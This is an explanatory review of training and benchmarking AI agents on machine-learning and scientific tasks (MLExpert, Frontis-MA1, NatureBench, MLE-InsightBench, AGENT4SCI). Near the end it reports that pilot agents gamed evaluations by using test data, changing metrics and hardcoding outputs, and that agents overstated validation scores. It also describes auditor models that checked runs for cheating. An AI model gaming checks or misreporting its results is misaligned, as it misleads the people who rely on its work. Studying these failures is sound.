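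The trend $T_m$ is 0.2 if the score improves on the previous valid submission, −0.2 if it is worse, and 0 if it is unchanged or there was no previous one. An experiment that lifts a solution from no medal to bronze therefore earns 1.2 for every decision that led to it. The model can learn from that without waiting up to 12 hours for the attempt to end.

WIRL uses these rewards directly as weights, so a positive reward makes the decisions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. A submission without a medal always earns a negative reward, which is −0.2 if it is an improvement and −0.6, the same as for no submission, if it is worse. After a gold medal, even a slightly worse submission earns 1.8. This reward pushes the model towards medals and lets it experiment freely once it has them, whereas ML-Agent's favoured small, safe edits.

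### What each stage of MLExpert added

The medal rates below are averages over three test runs on Lite, with the standard error between runs.

| Training | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.9 ± 5.5 |
| General coding and tool use | 47.0 ± 1.5 |
| … then machine-learning and science demonstrations | 62.1 ± 1.5 |
| … then WIRL | 72.7 ± 2.6 |
| … or GRPO instead of WIRL | 56.1 ± 5.5 |
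| … or a PPO-style method instead of WIRL | 60.6 ± 4.0 |

The first stage had no special focus on machine learning, yet it may account for about a quarter of the total gain. That share is uncertain because the stage's 9-point gain is less than two standard errors. But the result fits the idea that much of what small models lack on Kaggle tasks is ordinary skill with code and tools.

Both standard reinforcement-learning methods ended up performing worse than the fine-tuned model they started from. The differences are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the methods didn't help than that they did harm. GRPO had to wait for whole attempts to finish and spent 88% of its time idle, compared with 39% for WIRL, so it would have made far fewer updates than WIRL in the same computing time.

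The 10.6-point gain from WIRL is over three standard errors, though the standard errors don't account for variation between training runs or in the choice of tasks. Removing the trend from the reward lowered the medal rate to 66.7%, and removing a correction for data collected by an older version of the model lowered it to 65.2%.

The team used one of the Lite tasks, an ecology task to identify birds from sound recordings, to illustrate how WIRL changes the model's behaviour. The models before and after WIRL began with similar solutions, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.58. The model without WIRL reached 0.88, while the model with WIRL reached 0.964 after moving from simple audio features to neural networks already trained on sound. This is a single example that the team picked, so it can't show how common such progress is.

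Most of the improvement remained when the scaffold changed. In Claude Code, the gain was 27 points (from 42.4% to 69.7%), compared with 35 in the model's own scaffold. MLExpert handled the change better than SandMLE's fine-tuned models, perhaps because its general training in tool use covered more than one way of working.

MLExpert's final medal rate is also 12 points higher than that of Frontis-MA1 with its standard search program, although MLExpert had a twentieth as many machine-learning tasks. Some of the gap may come from MLExpert's newer teachers and its H200 graphics processors, which have far more memory. But like the comparison with AceGRPO, the result suggests that good demonstrations and a good training signal matter more than thousands of extra tasks.

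### Keeping the test out of the training set

All three teams excluded MLE-bench competitions from training. If the 68 competitions that Cai and colleagues removed are all among the 75 in MLE-bench, they include at least 15 of the 22 in Lite, so training on all of MLE-Dojo would have included most of the test.

Comparing lists of competitions can miss competitions rerun under other names, and it is harder to apply to tasks that don't come from competitions. More than half of Frontis-MA1's tasks are based on ordinary Kaggle datasets, and Kaggle users sometimes re-upload a competition's data as a dataset with a new title. *Frontis-MA1* states that the team removed overlaps with all its test benchmarks, but it describes the method only for the competitions. A search for identical files or rows would be more convincing for the other 3,500 tasks.

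A few such copies among thousands of tasks probably couldn't explain a 21-point gain. A test from a different source is still valuable, and both teams chose NatureBench.

### Problems from published papers

*NatureBench* (2026) turns published research into tasks. Its developers began with about 5,500 articles published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. They looked for papers that proposed a computational method, claimed the best result so far and had public data. About 160 became working tasks, and 90 survived the final checks. The tasks cover six areas, including proteins, single cells, molecular design and physics.

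The agent gets the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method. It has four hours, usually one graphics processor, and no web search. To compare different metrics, the benchmark computes the relative gap

$$g = d\,\frac{m - m_{\text{paper}}}{|m_{\text{paper}}|}$$

where $m$ is the agent's score, $m_{\text{paper}}$ is the published one, and $d$ is 1 or −1 so that positive always means better. If a task has several datasets, $g$ is the average over them. An agent matches the published result if $g \geq 0$ and clearly beats it if $g > 0.1$.

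The second threshold is much harder to reach on some tasks than on others. If a paper reports an AUC of 0.95, even a perfect score gives a $g$ of only 0.05, so no agent can clearly beat the paper's result. But lowering a reported error from 0.05 to 0.04 gives a $g$ of 0.2.

The agent can also submit repeatedly and see its test score each time, as LoongFlow did on MLE-bench. The rules allow this here, and all agents have the same advantage. But the original researchers presumably didn't choose their methods by repeatedly checking test scores, so matching a paper's score is somewhat easier than it sounds. A separate model reviews each run afterwards and rejects those that exploited the feedback or made up their output.

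Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve agents tested in June 2026. It matched the published result on 43 of the 90 tasks and clearly beat it on 16.

In 900 runs by ten of the agents, 41% of the solutions used ordinary supervised prediction, which means turning the data into features, training a model on labelled examples and predicting the rest. The published papers relied more on methods designed for the structure of the problem. Converting a scientific problem into a familiar prediction problem accounted for 45.5% of the valid successes. Kaggle competitions teach this approach, so practice on them could help with biology or physics problems even if the model learns nothing about either field.

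The conversion slightly lowers the success rate. Agents matched the paper in 37.7% of runs when they used the same broad type of method and in 29.6% when they used another. The most common reason for failure was choosing an unsuitable method (45%), compared with 24% for running short of computing time.

### Ten of the easier tasks

Both teams used NatureBench Lite, which contains ten of the 90 NatureBench tasks. The Frontis-MA1 developers, who belong to the research group that built NatureBench, selected the ten and deliberately favoured tasks of moderate difficulty. On average, the twelve agents matched the published result on 73% of these ten tasks, compared with 33% of the full 90, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched all ten. A score of 70% on NatureBench Lite therefore doesn't mean that a model can match the published result in 70% of such papers.

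The ten tasks cover all six scientific areas but fewer types of problem. Six are regression tasks and two are classification tasks, such as predicting the properties of a molecule or detecting unusual patterns of diffusion. The other two involve grouping points in microscope data and modelling how gene activity changes over time. The subject matter was therefore new to Frontis-MA1, but most of the problems were of a type it had already seen.

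These are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the two models trained from it:

| Model | Scaffold | Matched | Clearly beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | AIRA-Evo | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Base model | OpenMLE-Evo | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Base model | Claude Code | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MLExpert | Claude Code | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Frontis-MA1 matched two more papers than the untrained model and clearly beat one more. This is encouraging, but with only ten tasks the transfer gain could easily be chance, and the team calls it "initial evidence". Changing the scaffold had at least as large an effect as training. The untrained model matched two, four or five papers depending on the scaffold.

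MLExpert's rise from zero to five papers clearly beaten is less likely to be due to chance. If training had no effect and each of the five changes were a coin flip, all five would go in its favour only about one time in 32. But this was a single run. Nex-N2.5-mini, another model of the same size, matched eight papers in Claude Code, one more than MLExpert, although it clearly beat only two.

*Frontis-MA1* describes one success in detail, on a task to predict how changes in a protein affect its function, using data from 11 experiments. The untrained model already did slightly better than the published result, with a $g$ of 0.024, and the trained one reached 0.116. This is just over the threshold for clearly beating the published result, which is enough to explain the increase from two to three. The winning program used chemical properties of the protein's amino acids, worked out from the training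 labels which positions mattered, and averaged several LightGBM models. Apart from the chemical features, these are methods a good Kaggle entrant would use on any tabular data.

### How far each test was from training

The two results look similar, but the tests held out different things.

| | Frontis-MA1 | MLExpert |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on tasks from Nature-family papers | None described | Yes, demonstrations on 77 tasks |
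| Scaffold in the test | Its own, adapted to NatureBench | Claude Code |
| General training in coding and tool use | No | Yes |

MLExpert's developers used NatureBench's approach to build training tasks from 164 other papers, in fields including biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. After filtering, demonstrations on 77 of these tasks remained. The team reports that these tasks share no data with the NatureBench test tasks. NatureBench Lite therefore tests MLExpert on new tasks built in the same way as some of its training tasks. The result supports transfer to new papers but is weak evidence that skills learned from competitions transfer to science.

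None of Frontis-MA1's three sources draws on Nature papers in this way. The 156 hand-picked tasks come from papers and benchmarks, so a few may be scientific, but they make up under 3% of the total. Frontis-MA1's test is therefore the better measure of transfer from competitions to science, and it also showed the smaller gain.

The order is reversed for the scaffold, because Frontis-MA1 worked inside the search program for which it had learned its four operations, while MLExpert used a general-purpose coding agent.

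Several differences could explain why MLExpert improved more. It practised on scientific papers, but it also had stronger teachers, learned to manage whole attempts, and had improved more on Kaggle competitions. A version of MLExpert trained without the 224 scientific demonstrations would show how much they contributed.

### Designing a scaffold for mathematics problems

*MLExpert* also includes two tests that don't involve building a predictor from a dataset. In one, MLExpert had to improve a small program that uses GPT-4.1-nano, a fairly weak language model, to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. MLExpert couldn't change the model, but it could change the prompts, have answers checked, or ask several times and take a vote, with at most ten calls per problem. It had four hours and could test its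 ideas on the 30 problems from 2025. The team then froze the program and tested it on 90 problems from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

| Who designed the program | Accuracy on 2025 (%) | Accuracy on unused years (%) | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one simple question) | 21.1 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Nobody (majority vote of five) | 24.4 | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| Base model | 28.9 | 23.3 | 5.7 |
| MLExpert before reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
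| MLExpert | 46.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 9.4 |

The base model's program was no better than a simple vote, while MLExpert's was right almost twice as often. More calls can't be the main reason, because the version of MLExpert before reinforcement learning reached 38.1% with fewer calls than the base model used. GPT-4.1-nano also can't have memorised all the answers, because it dates from April 2025 and MLExpert's program did just as well on the 2026 problems (44.4%) as on the older ones.

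The program's accuracy is well measured, with three attempts at each of 90 problems. MLExpert's reliability at designing such programs is much less certain, because each model contributed only one. A second search might have produced a better or worse program, so the differences between MLExpert, its earlier version and Kimi K3 may mean little. The 20-point gap between MLExpert and the base model is more persuasive, but it also rests on one search per model. The paper doesn't describe what MLExpert's program does, which makes it harder to tell whether the model applied a machine-learning habit, such as careful validation, or just a good way to prompt a language model.

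### Improving one part of an algorithm

The other test uses *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research problems. Each task lets the agent change one component of an experiment, such as the rule for compressing a model's weights, and fixes the rest. The benchmark tests every solution in several settings and blocks easy gains such as using a bigger model. The agent therefore has to find a better component and can't rely on the usual Kaggle methods of adding features, training longer or averaging many models.

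MLExpert's developers chose 12 tasks from the benchmark's smaller version, one from each of 12 areas, and gave the base model and MLExpert five hours per task in MLExpert's own scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the base model averaged 0.322 and MLExpert averaged 0.425.

| Task | Base model | MLExpert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs | 0.000 | 0.371 | +0.371 |
| Reinforcement learning with a few fixed actions | 0.142 | 0.425 | +0.283 |
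| Order of filling in masked words | 0.148 | 0.387 | +0.239 |
| Evolutionary search with several goals | 0.161 | 0.350 | +0.190 |
| Clustering | 0.440 | 0.525 | +0.085 |
| Activation function for image networks | 0.773 | 0.804 | +0.031 |
| Training that protects privacy | 0.360 | 0.391 | +0.031 |
| Compressing a model's weights | 0.444 | 0.457 | +0.013 |
| Imitation learning for robots | 0.436 | 0.445 | +0.009 |
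| Predicting the effects of mutations | 0.510 | 0.519 | +0.009 |
| Building 3D scenes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Forecasting time series | 0.445 | 0.428 | −0.018 |

MLExpert did better than the base model on ten tasks, tied on one and did worse on one, which would be very unlikely by chance. But 87% of the total gain came from four tasks, and the median gain was only 0.03. These four are among the five tasks on which the base model scored below 0.2. On causal graphs the base model scored zero, which may mean it never produced a working solution. Where the base model was already competent, training added little. As with ML-Agent, much of the transfer seems to consist of avoiding poor results.

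It's also unclear which part of the training transferred. For MLS-Bench and NatureBench, the paper reports scores for only the base model and the finished MLExpert. For AIME, it also reports a score for the version after both stages of fine-tuning. No test outside Kaggle includes the model after only the first stage, which was general practice with code and tools, so that stage could account for much of the improvement. Frontis-MA1 had no such stage, so its smaller gain on NatureBench is easier to attribute to machine-learning practice.

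Results got worse on only one task, time-series forecasting, which is among the closest to a Kaggle competition. They barely changed on the only natural-science task, predicting the effects of mutations, although MLExpert's training had included demonstrations from biology papers.

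## MLE-InsightBench: lessons from past competitions applied to new ones

Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert store what they learned in the model's weights. An agent can instead keep its weights fixed and read written advice from past tasks when it starts a new one. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested such advice with a new benchmark, MLE-InsightBench. Advice drawn from 148 past competitions improved an agent's average score on all 12 test competitions, 11 of them significantly.

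The reported improvement of 123.9% depends on an unusual scale. It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the lessons, because the agent thought for much longer whenever it had them. But the benefit is too consistent to be chance, and one task shows in detail how a lesson from one subject can prevent a mistake in another.

### Experience as text

Some agents use advice written by people. AutoMind's library, for example, draws on 3,237 forum posts about 455 Kaggle competitions, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026). *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, ML-Master 2.0, that writes its own. After each competition, a language model condenses the agent's log into a short text about what worked, such as which type of image model to start from. The agent stores the text with a vector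 representing the competition's description. For a new task, it retrieves the advice whose vectors are similar enough to the new task's and adds it to the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues filled this store with advice from 407 Kaggle competitions, leaving out those in MLE-bench. On MLE-bench Lite, the agent won 16 medals with the advice and 12 without it, though each setup was run only once.

Any model can use written advice, a person can check it, and adding a lesson requires no training. But the advice can also give away the answer to a test task. A note on how the winners of a competition built their model is useful general advice for most tasks, but it is close to a solution if that competition is the test task.

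### Why excluding a competition by name is not enough

Removing the test competitions from the sources, as Zhu and colleagues did, can still leave parts of their solutions available to the agent. Jin and colleagues show this with two competitions in their collection, the AI Mathematical Olympiad's Progress Prize 1 and Progress Prize 2. If the first is the test task and a developer excludes it by name, the second remains among the sources. The second prize builds on the first, according to its description, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first prize's winning solution, so the agent could still receive part of that solution.

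Retrieval by similarity makes the problem worse because the closest match is likely to be a later edition of the same competition. Concerns about this kind of outside knowledge also contributed to the pause of the MLE-bench leaderboard.

MLE-InsightBench instead splits competitions according to whether one could have influenced another. Jin and colleagues collected 160 competitions launched since 2020 for which gold-medal teams had published their solutions. They grouped the competition descriptions into 12 domains, such as medical images, finance and sports tournaments, including one for competitions that fit nowhere else. They then held out one target from each domain and kept the other 148 competitions as sources. A competition qualifies as a source only if no target could have influenced it, which rules out, for example, later editions of a target and competitions that reuse a target's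 solutions.

Earlier editions of a target competition may stay among the sources, since a human entrant could have studied them too. The rule therefore excludes the answers but doesn't make the targets unfamiliar. For example, the sources include the 2024 edition of the Image Matching Challenge, whose 2025 edition has the largest reported gain.

It is also hard to rule out that a target influenced the advice given for it. Four of the 12 targets date from 2022 or 2023, and some of the advice for them can come from later competitions in other domains. The winners of those later competitions may have picked up a technique from a target without mentioning it.

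GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which wrote the advice, may also have memorised the targets' solutions during training. This could help only the runs with advice, whereas solutions memorised by the agent's own model could help runs with or without it. Jin and colleagues limited the risk by giving GPT-5.6 Sol Pro no files from the targets, blocking web addresses linked to them, and requiring it to support every piece of advice with passages from the sources.

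### Three types of advice

The advice-writing agent, MLE-InsightForge, read the winners' code and write-ups and produced three types of advice:

- Competition advice (148 texts) explains the decisions behind the winning solutions in one competition.
- Domain advice (12 texts) combines what several competitions in a domain have in common and drops anything that only one of them supports.
- Improvement advice (16 texts) describes a problem, such as a program that exceeds the time limit, and how to fix it. MLE-InsightForge condensed these texts from 1,068 examples across all domains.

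Most items of advice state a condition, an action and a reason, so an agent can skip any that don't apply. Writing all the texts cost $903. For each new competition, the agent receives the advice for its domain, the advice from past competitions in that domain, and all 16 improvement texts.

Jin and colleagues compared two ways of supplying the advice. The "playbook" version puts all of it in the prompt from the start. The "skills" version keeps the domain advice in the prompt but lists the competition and improvement texts only by name and short description, and the agent can open the full texts at any point.

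### Results on the 12 targets

The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ran six times on each task, for up to 12 hours each time. Scores range from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the number of tasks with a significant improvement, before and after correcting for testing 12 tasks at once.

| Advice | Average score | Reasoning tokens per run | Significant | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 20,400 | – | – |
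| All types, as skills | 0.676 | 68,100 | 11 | 11 |
| All types, as a playbook | 0.673 | 66,600 | 11 | 10 |
| Domain only | 0.595 | 77,900 | 9 | 2 |
| Competition only | 0.608 | 77,800 | 8 | 4 |
| Improvement only | 0.611 | 74,400 | 8 | 0 |

When agents were given advice as skills, their average score rose on all 12 tasks. If the advice made no difference, this would happen about one time in 4,000. The improvement was significant on 11 tasks, including finding aneurysms in brain scans, converting images of heart recordings into data, and estimating plant biomass from photographs. It was not significant on the task of predicting how many likes a YouTube video gets.

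Each type of advice alone provided about four fifths of the full gain. Surprisingly, the improvement texts, which draw mostly on other domains, did as well as advice from closely related competitions. This could mean that much of what winners know applies to almost any task.

It could also mean that the content of the advice matters less than it seems. With any type of advice, the agent used more than three times as many reasoning tokens and worked for 282 to 337 minutes instead of 228. A long list of recommendations may simply make a model more careful. Giving the agent equally long but irrelevant advice would test this, much as Zheng and colleagues gave FOREAGENT's predictor irrelevant context.

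The agent chose to open the full text of a skill in only 19 of the 72 runs with skills, so most of the benefit must have come from the domain advice and the short descriptions.

Another possibility is that the agent benefited from the general knowledge of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which wrote the advice and is probably a stronger model than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol Pro for advice without showing it any sources would show how much the past competitions contributed. A smaller experiment suggests that advice can help stronger models too. Jin and colleagues gave the same texts to GPT-6.1 Sol on two of the targets. Its score on image matching rose from 42.8 to 52.0, where a gold medal requires 43.3. On YouTube likes, the improvement was again not significant. GPT-6.1 Sol opened at least one text in every run that provided them.

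### What the 123.9% measures

Jin and colleagues convert each run's score $x$ on task $t$ to

$$N = \frac{x - L_t}{U_t - L_t}$$

where $L_t$ and $U_t$ are the worst and best scores among 18 runs: six without advice, six with skills and six with the playbook. For errors, they reverse the sign first. The 123.9% is the relative increase in the average, $(0.676 - 0.302)/0.302$.

This percentage depends heavily on the worst runs, because they determine where zero is. If one more run on every task had gone badly enough to double the range, the two averages would have been 0.651 and 0.838, and the improvement would have been 29%.

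The effect is largest on image matching, where the reported gain is 681% but the raw score rose by 67%, from 21.1 to 35.2. The reported figures imply that the worst run scored about 19.0. The runs without advice therefore averaged only slightly above zero on the new scale, and dividing by such a small number gives a very large percentage.

The scale also doesn't show how good the solutions are, since a run can score 1 by being the best of 18 poor ones. On YouTube likes, the average error was about 0.025 with or without advice, much worse than the median human's 0.017.

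None of this affects the significance tests, which depend only on how the runs rank within each task. The tests are better evidence that the advice helped than the headline figure is.

### A lesson about delayed data

The clearest example is a competition to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will produce and use each hour. The four source competitions in its domain are about COVID-19 cases, small businesses and retail sales, and none involves energy. Yet the mean error fell from 228 without advice to 64.8 with it, and every run with advice beat the best run without it.

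During the test, the competition reveals the data one day at a time. The most recent electricity figures and customer records are always two days old. In one run without advice, the agent wrote a program that expected fresher data. To predict a given hour, the program used average electricity figures up to two hours earlier and the same day's record of the customer's installed solar capacity.

These values exist in the training data, so the program did well in validation, with an error of 29.2. They were missing from the test data, so the program replaced them with zeros, and its error rose to 234.2. That is close to the average of 228, so such failures were probably typical of the runs without advice.

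The lesson that prevented this was to train only on information that will be available when the program has to make a prediction. The domain advice was to use past values from at least one forecasting period earlier and to match outside data to the date it became available. The second recommendation came from the competition on small businesses, where using later census figures for earlier months had made forecasts look too accurate. One of the improvement texts also included advice to test each version under the same delays as in real use.

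In a run with all this advice, the agent used electricity figures that were at least 48 hours old and customer records from two days earlier. It also predicted production per unit of solar capacity and multiplied the result by the current capacity. This idea also came from the small-business competition, where the number of businesses per resident depends on a changing population. The program's validation error was 31.9 and its test error was 57.1.

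The program without advice had the lower validation error, so an agent comparing the two would have chosen the wrong one. More search wouldn't have helped, because validation error was the wrong measure. The lesson transferred because the two competitions share a structure, even though their subjects are unrelated.

### When validation doesn't resemble the test

Hambardzumyan and colleagues used a fixed, hidden set of validation rows, and their agent's choice after 24 hours was only about 4 percentile points worse than a choice based on test scores. But they drew those rows at random from the training data, which works if the test data resemble the training data, as in most of MLE-bench. Such rows wouldn't have caught the electricity mistake, because they also contain the values that are missing from the test data.

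Noise and changed conditions are therefore separate problems. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers another possible explanation for the noise, which it hasn't tested: independent attempts each design their own validation split, so their scores aren't comparable. A common split would make the scores comparable, but only a realistic split would fix the problem of changed conditions.

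Agents make similar mistakes with financial data. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), the data cover a series of periods, and agents predict outcomes over 20 days. Neighbouring periods overlap, so an agent that sets aside random periods for validation has already trained on nearly the same data. In 26 of 28 runs that did this, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above its actual score. When the instructions required a gap between the training and validation periods, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049.

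Stronger models often avoided the mistake without help. In one part of the experiment, Anthropic's Sonnet model chose random periods in 18 of 35 runs, compared with five for Opus and none for Fable. Advice about validation may therefore become less useful as models improve.

Careful splitting isn't always enough, however, because a single past period can be a poor guide to later ones. In the same experiment, agents could check their predictions on a practice period. In that period, 96% of valid runs scored below zero, but 98% went on to score above zero in all four test rounds.

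### HASTE: sorting advice by scope

Giving an agent more advice doesn't necessarily improve its results. *Why Solve It Twice?*, published in June 2026, presents HASTE, an agent that writes notes after each competition and sorts them by scope. Of its 159 notes, 5 apply to all tasks, 46 to one domain (such as text or images), and 108 to a single competition.

The team tested the sorting on eight MLE-bench Lite competitions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, running each condition once. With notes sorted by scope, the agent received about 37 per task and won medals in all eight competitions. With all 159 notes in the prompt, it won medals in five, the same number as with no notes. The agent wrote twice as much text with the unsorted notes as with none, and the notes sometimes misled it. In the toxic-comments competition, for instance, it repeatedly tried a language model too large for the available memory.

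The whole difference in medals comes from three competitions:

| Competition | Sorted notes | All notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.987 (bronze) | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| Free pizza requests | 0.798 (silver) | 0.599 | 0.481 |
| Bird recordings | 0.964 (gold) | 0.860 | 0.832 |

The paper's own test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for a difference of eight medals to five, so the difference could easily be chance. Chan and colleagues also list the toxic comments competition among those where the top and median human scores hardly differ, so a difference of 0.002 can decide a medal. The pizza data contain the leaked column described earlier.

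More importantly, the sorted notes included those from earlier attempts at the same competition. The comparison therefore doesn't test transfer to unseen tasks.

The groups may not have had equal chances either. All eight scores with sorted notes match the scores from HASTE's main run through MLE-bench Lite to three decimals, so they probably come from the same runs. In the main run, the agent got a second attempt at any competition where it hadn't won a medal. It won medals for toxic comments and bird recordings, among others, only on the second attempt. It won the pizza medal on the first attempt, but with only five notes stored. If these are the same runs, sorting 159 notes explains little of the difference.

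The second attempts also account for HASTE's larger claim, a rise in the medal rate from 40.9% to 77.3%. The agent won medals in 9 of the 22 competitions at first, then retried the other 13 with more notes and won medals in eight of them. It didn't use competition-specific notes for the retries, but its general notes could still contain lessons from the failed first attempts. Four of those 13 first attempts already had 50 or more notes, so they weren't really without experience. The team would have to retry the failed competitions without any new notes to show how many medals come from a second attempt alone.

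### When advice makes agents worse

Studies of other agents also find that advice can make results worse. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) had several models write advice and several others use it. The advice improved results in 75% of the combinations and worsened them in 25%. It worsened results in 13% of combinations for spreadsheets and software repair, but in 47% for the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Models that were better at the tasks didn't necessarily write better advice.

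Lessons about single steps may transfer better than lessons about whole tasks. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested agents on office work, everyday apps and data analysis. On all three benchmarks, the main agent did worse with advice about whole tasks than with no advice. With advice about single steps, it scored about the same as with no advice on two benchmarks and 12.4 points higher on the third. This fits the electricity example, in which the agent reused a few separate decisions from the small-business competition rather than the complete solution.

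Even relevant expert material doesn't reliably help. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) gave agents papers and code related to their tasks. Results improved in 20 of 36 comparisons, got worse in 15 and stayed the same in one, which is about what chance would produce. The material in MLE-InsightBench may have worked better because MLE-InsightForge had already broken it into separate decisions and stated when each applies. Giving the agent the winners' original write-ups instead would show whether that preparation was the reason.

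## AGENT4SCI: frontier agents on scientific benchmarks

Most of the training experiments so far used a known list of tasks. Commercial agents such as Claude Code are stronger, but their makers don't publish the tasks used to train them. In *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026), Zhong, Li and colleagues tested four such agents on AGENT4SCI, a set of 25 tasks from 20 published scientific benchmarks. Each agent started from the best published method and tried to improve it.

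At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, and the agents' average improvements ranged from 4.4% to 10.4%. Most of the gains came from standard machine-learning techniques rather than new scientific ideas. The study shows that general-purpose agents can be useful in many sciences, but it can't show how much of their skill transferred from other tasks.

### Choosing tasks that agents can improve

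Ten of the 20 benchmarks come from one track of NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Of the track's 497 papers, 207 concerned a scientific field. Claude Opus 4.6 scored these against seven criteria, then the team checked its judgements, reviewed the code and kept ten. The other ten benchmarks come from other conferences and journals.

The criteria require public data and code, a method that trains within six hours on one H200 graphics processor, and a published result with room for improvement. They also require validation data that resemble the test data. Nearly half of the 207 papers failed this criterion, often because they were designed to test generalisation to new conditions. AGENT4SCI is therefore a poor test for mistakes like the one in the Estonian electricity task.

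The team reran every published method and used the new results as baselines. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent had one run per task, with 12 hours and eight H200 processors for each run.

### Preventing agents from looking up the answers

In a pilot study, agents worked directly in the original researchers' code, and on 5 of 12 tasks they gamed the evaluation. They reported results on only part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, changed the metric or wrote the final outputs into the program.

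For the main study, Zhong and colleagues kept the test data in a separate container. A second agent scored each finished solution there, and a third read the full log for signs of cheating but flagged no runs. Auditing agents from three companies agreed in their verdicts on a sample of 40 runs, and all three caught the five known cases of cheating from the pilot.

The instructions forbid downloading test data, which suggests that the agents had internet access. An auditor can spot a download in the log but can't tell from the log whether a model remembers test answers or a better method from its training.

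### Results by field

The table shows the best agent's improvement on each benchmark and the average over all four agents in each field.

| Field | Benchmarks | Best agent's gain (%) | Average of four agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Power grids; dark-matter signals | 64.4; 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Astronomy | Images of Mars; transient objects | 46.4; 1.5 | 18.3 |
| Chemistry | Mixtures; mass spectra | 17.4; 14.2 | 11.2 |
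| Ecology | Dead trees; forest carbon | 17.8; 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Geography | Crop types; terraced fields | 11.2; 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Neuroscience | Intelligence from brain networks | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Genomics | DNA activity | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Bioengineering | Five on proteins, RNA and drugs | 1.1 to 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Cosmology | Simulated universes | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Biology | Sharpening microscope images | 1.4 | 0.3 |
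| Geology | Identifying minerals | 4.8 | −0.7 |

Opus had the highest average gain (10.4%), followed by Sonnet (9.6%), Gemini (6.8%) and Codex (4.4%). Over half of Opus's total gain came from the power-grid and Mars-image tasks, and its median gain was 5.6%, slightly below Sonnet's 5.9%.

The best-agent figures are also slightly inflated because each is the highest of four test scores. This matters most where gains are small. On transient objects, which change in brightness, the best gain was 1.5%, but gains across four runs of Opus alone ranged from −0.3% to 0.9%.

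Sonnet was the only agent that never fell below the baseline. Gemini fell below it on five benchmarks, Codex on four and Opus on two. Gemini and Codex both did worse than the baseline on forest carbon and RNA design, as did Gemini and Opus on minerals. Gemini also often failed to save a usable model. It had one after the first run on only 13 of the 20 benchmarks, and its winning result on dark-matter signals took five runs. Codex typically wrote one long script within the first hour and waited for it to finish without studying intermediate results.

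### Forest carbon and dead trees

The carbon benchmark, CarbonGlobe, tests forecasts of the carbon in the world's forests over several decades. Opus reduced the error by 14.7%, from 0.604 to 0.515, and Sonnet reduced it by 12.4%. Codex increased the error by 1.3% and Gemini by 4.1%.

The original paper reported an error of 0.571, which is lower than the baseline, partly because its authors had used the test set to choose their final model. Opus's result is 9.8% better than the paper's. Opus combined 14 versions of the published model, a standard Kaggle technique that requires no knowledge of forests. Training took about 49 GPU-hours.

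The other ecology benchmark, TreeFinder, involves marking dead trees in aerial photographs of the United States. All four agents did well, with gains of 12.9% to 17.8%. Opus raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed trees and false alarms, from 52.6 to 62.0. This result is much better evidence of useful work in ecology than FOREAGENT's cactus task, which left almost no room for improvement. However, like the cactus task, TreeFinder is a very common type of problem.

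### Known techniques in new places

Zhong and colleagues describe most of the gains as engineering. Opus tuned settings such as the learning rate in 56% of the tasks and changed the model's architecture in 44%. Codex and Gemini also relied mostly on tuning, and methods specific to the scientific problem were rare.

Tuning alone can't explain the results, however. On six benchmarks, the team repeated the experiment but let Opus change only the existing settings.

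| Benchmark | Opus, average of four runs (%) | Opus, tuning only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transient objects | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DNA activity | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Dark-matter signals | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Chemical mixtures | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Images of Mars | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| Power grids | 47.9 | 4.6 |

Much of the rest came from known techniques that the original researchers hadn't used. To detect cones on Mars, for example, Opus replaced the published detector, RetinaNet, with Faster R-CNN, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, two years before RetinaNet. General machine-learning skill evidently does carry over to unfamiliar sciences, at least in choosing among existing methods.

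The power-grid result came closer to a new idea. Opus added a version of the evaluation metric to the model's training loss. The metric measures how far a prediction violates the physics of the grid. This gain was also the least reliable, at about 65% in two of the four runs and about 30% in the other two.

### Instructions written after seeing the failures

The team then gave Opus and Codex three sets of written instructions: to review the literature and try bold ideas first, to keep all the processors busy, and to ask themselves every hour whether they were only tuning. Opus's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, with improvements on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. Codex's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%.

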